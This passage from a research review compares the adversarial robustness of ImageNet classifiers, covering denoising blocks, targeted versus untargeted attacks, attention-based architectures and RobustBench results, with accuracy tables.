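The winner of the 2017 competition scored only 0.04% in this test. It used the High-level representation Guided Denoiser, a pixel denoiser that Athalye and Carlini defeated. Two of the five attack programs caused most of its failures, but it reached only 13.4% against the other three. Adversarial training without denoising was far more effective.

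A ResNeXt-101 with a non-local denoising block after every residual block won the defence track of CAAD 2018. It correctly labelled 50.6% of a secret set of images against all 48 competing attacks, again with a budget of 32. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other entry scored below 10%. The competition compared whole systems, so the ten-point lead doesn't show how much the blocks contributed. Under a 100-step white-box attack with ε = 16, the winning entry scored 40.4%, about five points below the ResNet-152 with four blocks.

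### Tests with untargeted attacks

All the white-box tests above used random targets. This makes the attacker's task much harder on ImageNet, because with 1,000 classes a random target is rarely similar to the true class. Suppose a photograph of a husky has logits of 10 for "husky", 9 for "malamute" and −2 for "teapot", and the budget lets the attacker close a gap of 5. An untargeted attack can easily change the label to "malamute". An attack aimed at "teapot" must close a gap of 12 and may leave the label unchanged.

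Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, ran an untargeted attack on the published networks. Each step raised the highest wrong logit relative to the correct one. They also trained their own versions with a budget of 4, and another network with their own method, the local linearity regularizer (LLR). The table gives accuracy on 1,000 images, except in the last column, which gives the share of images that a separate attack caused the network to classify as a randomly chosen class.

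| Budget | ResNet-152 | Clean | Untargeted attack | Random target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Published, no blocks | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16 | Published, with blocks | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 16 | LLR | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |
| 4 | Retrained, no blocks | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4 | Retrained, with blocks | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| 4 | LLR | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |

The published network with blocks kept 42.6% accuracy in Xie and colleagues' longest test but only 7.5% here. The two tests used different numbers of images, but that can't explain a gap of 35 points. The results at ε = 4 show that random targets can be misleading. Attacks aimed at a random class succeeded on at most 1 image in 200, while attacks that accepted any wrong class left all three networks below 50% accuracy.

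Neither comparison shows a clear benefit from the blocks. Networks with them scored 1.2 points higher at ε = 16 and 0.8 points lower at ε = 4, with standard errors of about 1.1 and 2.2 points if the scores are treated as independent. The test at ε = 4 is too small to rule out a gain of 3 points like the one in the original experiments. It also relies on a reimplementation by researchers who were proposing a competing method and who used a smoother activation function than the usual one.

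Their method, LLR, searches within the perturbation budget for the point where the loss differs most from a straight-line prediction based on its gradient, then penalises that difference during training. At ε = 4, it raised robust accuracy by 7.3 points over ordinary adversarial training, a larger gain than the blocks produced in either study. It also cut training time from 36 hours to 7 on the same hardware, because it needed only two attack steps per update instead of 30. At ε = 16, it brought no benefit and reduced clean accuracy considerably.

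Qin and colleagues doubt that 16 is a sensible budget for ImageNet. Their adversarial images at that size seemed to contain parts of objects from other classes, so a person could see the changes. The 7.5% score is therefore partly due to an overly large budget, but it still shows that the 42.6% doesn't apply to an attacker who will accept any wrong label.

The untargeted scores may also be too high. A stronger attack targets every wrong class in turn, which on ImageNet could take several days on 50 graphics processors. On CIFAR-10, where it was practical, this attack reduced the accuracy of one adversarially trained network from 55.3% to 49.8%.

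A new trial of the blocks should compare them with empty blocks under an untargeted attack and train each network more than once. It should also report clean accuracy, since a general improvement in classification could otherwise look like resistance to attack.

### Attention in later classifiers

Many later image classifiers use self-attention throughout, so they provide indirect evidence about non-local averaging. *Exploring Self-attention for Image Recognition* (2020) found self-attention networks much more robust than convolutional ones to white-box PGD, but the attacks were again targeted.

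Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, compared adversarially trained networks of similar size under untargeted attacks. Training used only L∞ perturbations with ε = 4. The L2 attack had a limit of 510 grey levels (2 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the L0 attack could change 100 pixels. These are the accuracies on 1,000 images, in per cent:

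| Network | Attention | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 68.9 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 6.6 |
| DeiT-S | Between positions | 66.4 | 35.6 | 40.1 | 24.5 |
| XCiT-S | Between channels | 72.8 | 41.7 | 45.3 | 20.8 |
| Modified ResNet-50 | None | 69.9 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 14.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | None | 70.7 | 46.2 | 30.6 | 16.4 |

DeiT-S is a transformer that compares all positions, which makes it the closest of these networks to non-local averaging. It was no better than the ResNet-50 against the L∞ attack, and the two best networks have no attention. XCiT-S did better than DeiT-S, but its attention compares channels instead of positions, and it also contains convolutions.

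However, DeiT-S was twice as accurate as the ResNet-50 under the L2 attack and nearly four times as accurate under the L0 attack, neither of which was used in training. Non-local means on pixels is particularly weak against L0 attacks, so attention inside a network can behave very differently from the pixel filter it resembles.

Attention may not be the main cause of this advantage either. Croce and Hein changed a ResNet-50 step by step, giving each version a short course of adversarial training:

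| Change to ResNet-50 | Clean | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| Smoother activation function (GELU) | 61.8 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| Patch stem | 61.4 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| Patch stem and GELU | 64.4 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Patch stem, GELU and depth-wise convolutions | 64.6 | 35.0 | 38.2 |

A patch stem is a first layer that divides the image into separate squares, as transformers do. This change alone more than doubled accuracy under the L2 attack. A depth-wise convolution filters each channel separately. The version in the table also has wider layers. Together, the three changes raised accuracy under the L∞ attack by 6.9 points without comparing distant positions.

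The comparison between complete networks is less controlled than this series, because DeiT-S and XCiT-S came from other research groups with different training methods. It can't rule out a benefit from attention, but it shows that changes to local operations can bring larger gains than Xie and colleagues found for their blocks, although the budgets differ.

Robustness also depends on training details. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the largest XCiT network became more robust than the next smaller one only after training with a two-step attack instead of a single-step one, reaching 47.6% at ε = 4. In 2023, Singh, Croce and Hein developed a training scheme that worked for both convolutional networks and transformers. They also found that replacing the patch stem with a few convolutions improved robustness to L1 and L2 attacks not used in training.

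### Robust ImageNet classifiers in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, which includes untargeted attacks. Its ImageNet ranking uses a perturbation budget of ε = 4, so its scores can't be compared with Xie and colleagues' results, which used ε = 16 and random targets. The nearest equivalent to a RobustBench score for the denoising blocks is Qin and colleagues' 38.9%, though AutoAttack might have produced a lower figure.

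In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the 30 ImageNet networks on the leaderboard, the newest of which dates from 2024. Their average robust accuracy was 46.7%. The best, a Swin-L transformer with an added operation called MeanSparse, reached 62.1% and had a clean accuracy of 78.8%.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give figures for four adversarially trained networks on the same 1,000 images, also with ε = 4:

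| Network | Attention | Parameters (millions) | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | None | 45 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Between all positions | 87 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | None | 198 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Within windows | 197 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are nearly the same size and had similar training. Swin-L leads by 2.2 points, but each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Swin-L also limits its attention to windows within the feature map, so even a real lead wouldn't be evidence for averaging over the whole image. ResNet-101 is much smaller and had a shorter training schedule, which could explain much of its lower score.

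Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared each ImageNet network on the leaderboard with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture and found that the leaderboard networks were 8.5 points less accurate on average. The best ordinary classifier in the comparison had a clean accuracy of 91.0%, 12.2 points above the most robust network.

High robust accuracy also doesn't mean that a network classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. A network involved in the disagreement matched an individual's choice only about half the time, no better than guessing. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice about 86% of the time. The pictures were deliberately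 selected to be hard for those networks, but 17 other robust networks that weren't used to create the pictures also agreed with people less often (67%) than people agreed with one another (81%).

MeanSparse, the operation in the top ImageNet entry, is a recent feature filter that suppresses small variations of the features around their mean. Unlike the denoising block, it is applied to a network that has already had adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, it appeared to raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%. According to RobustBench, an attack adapted to the operation then reduced accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's. On CIFAR-100, accuracy likewise appeared to rise from 42.7% to 44.8% but was 42.3% in RobustBench's results. The 62.1% on ImageNet comes from standard AutoAttack, so an adapted attack might lower it too.
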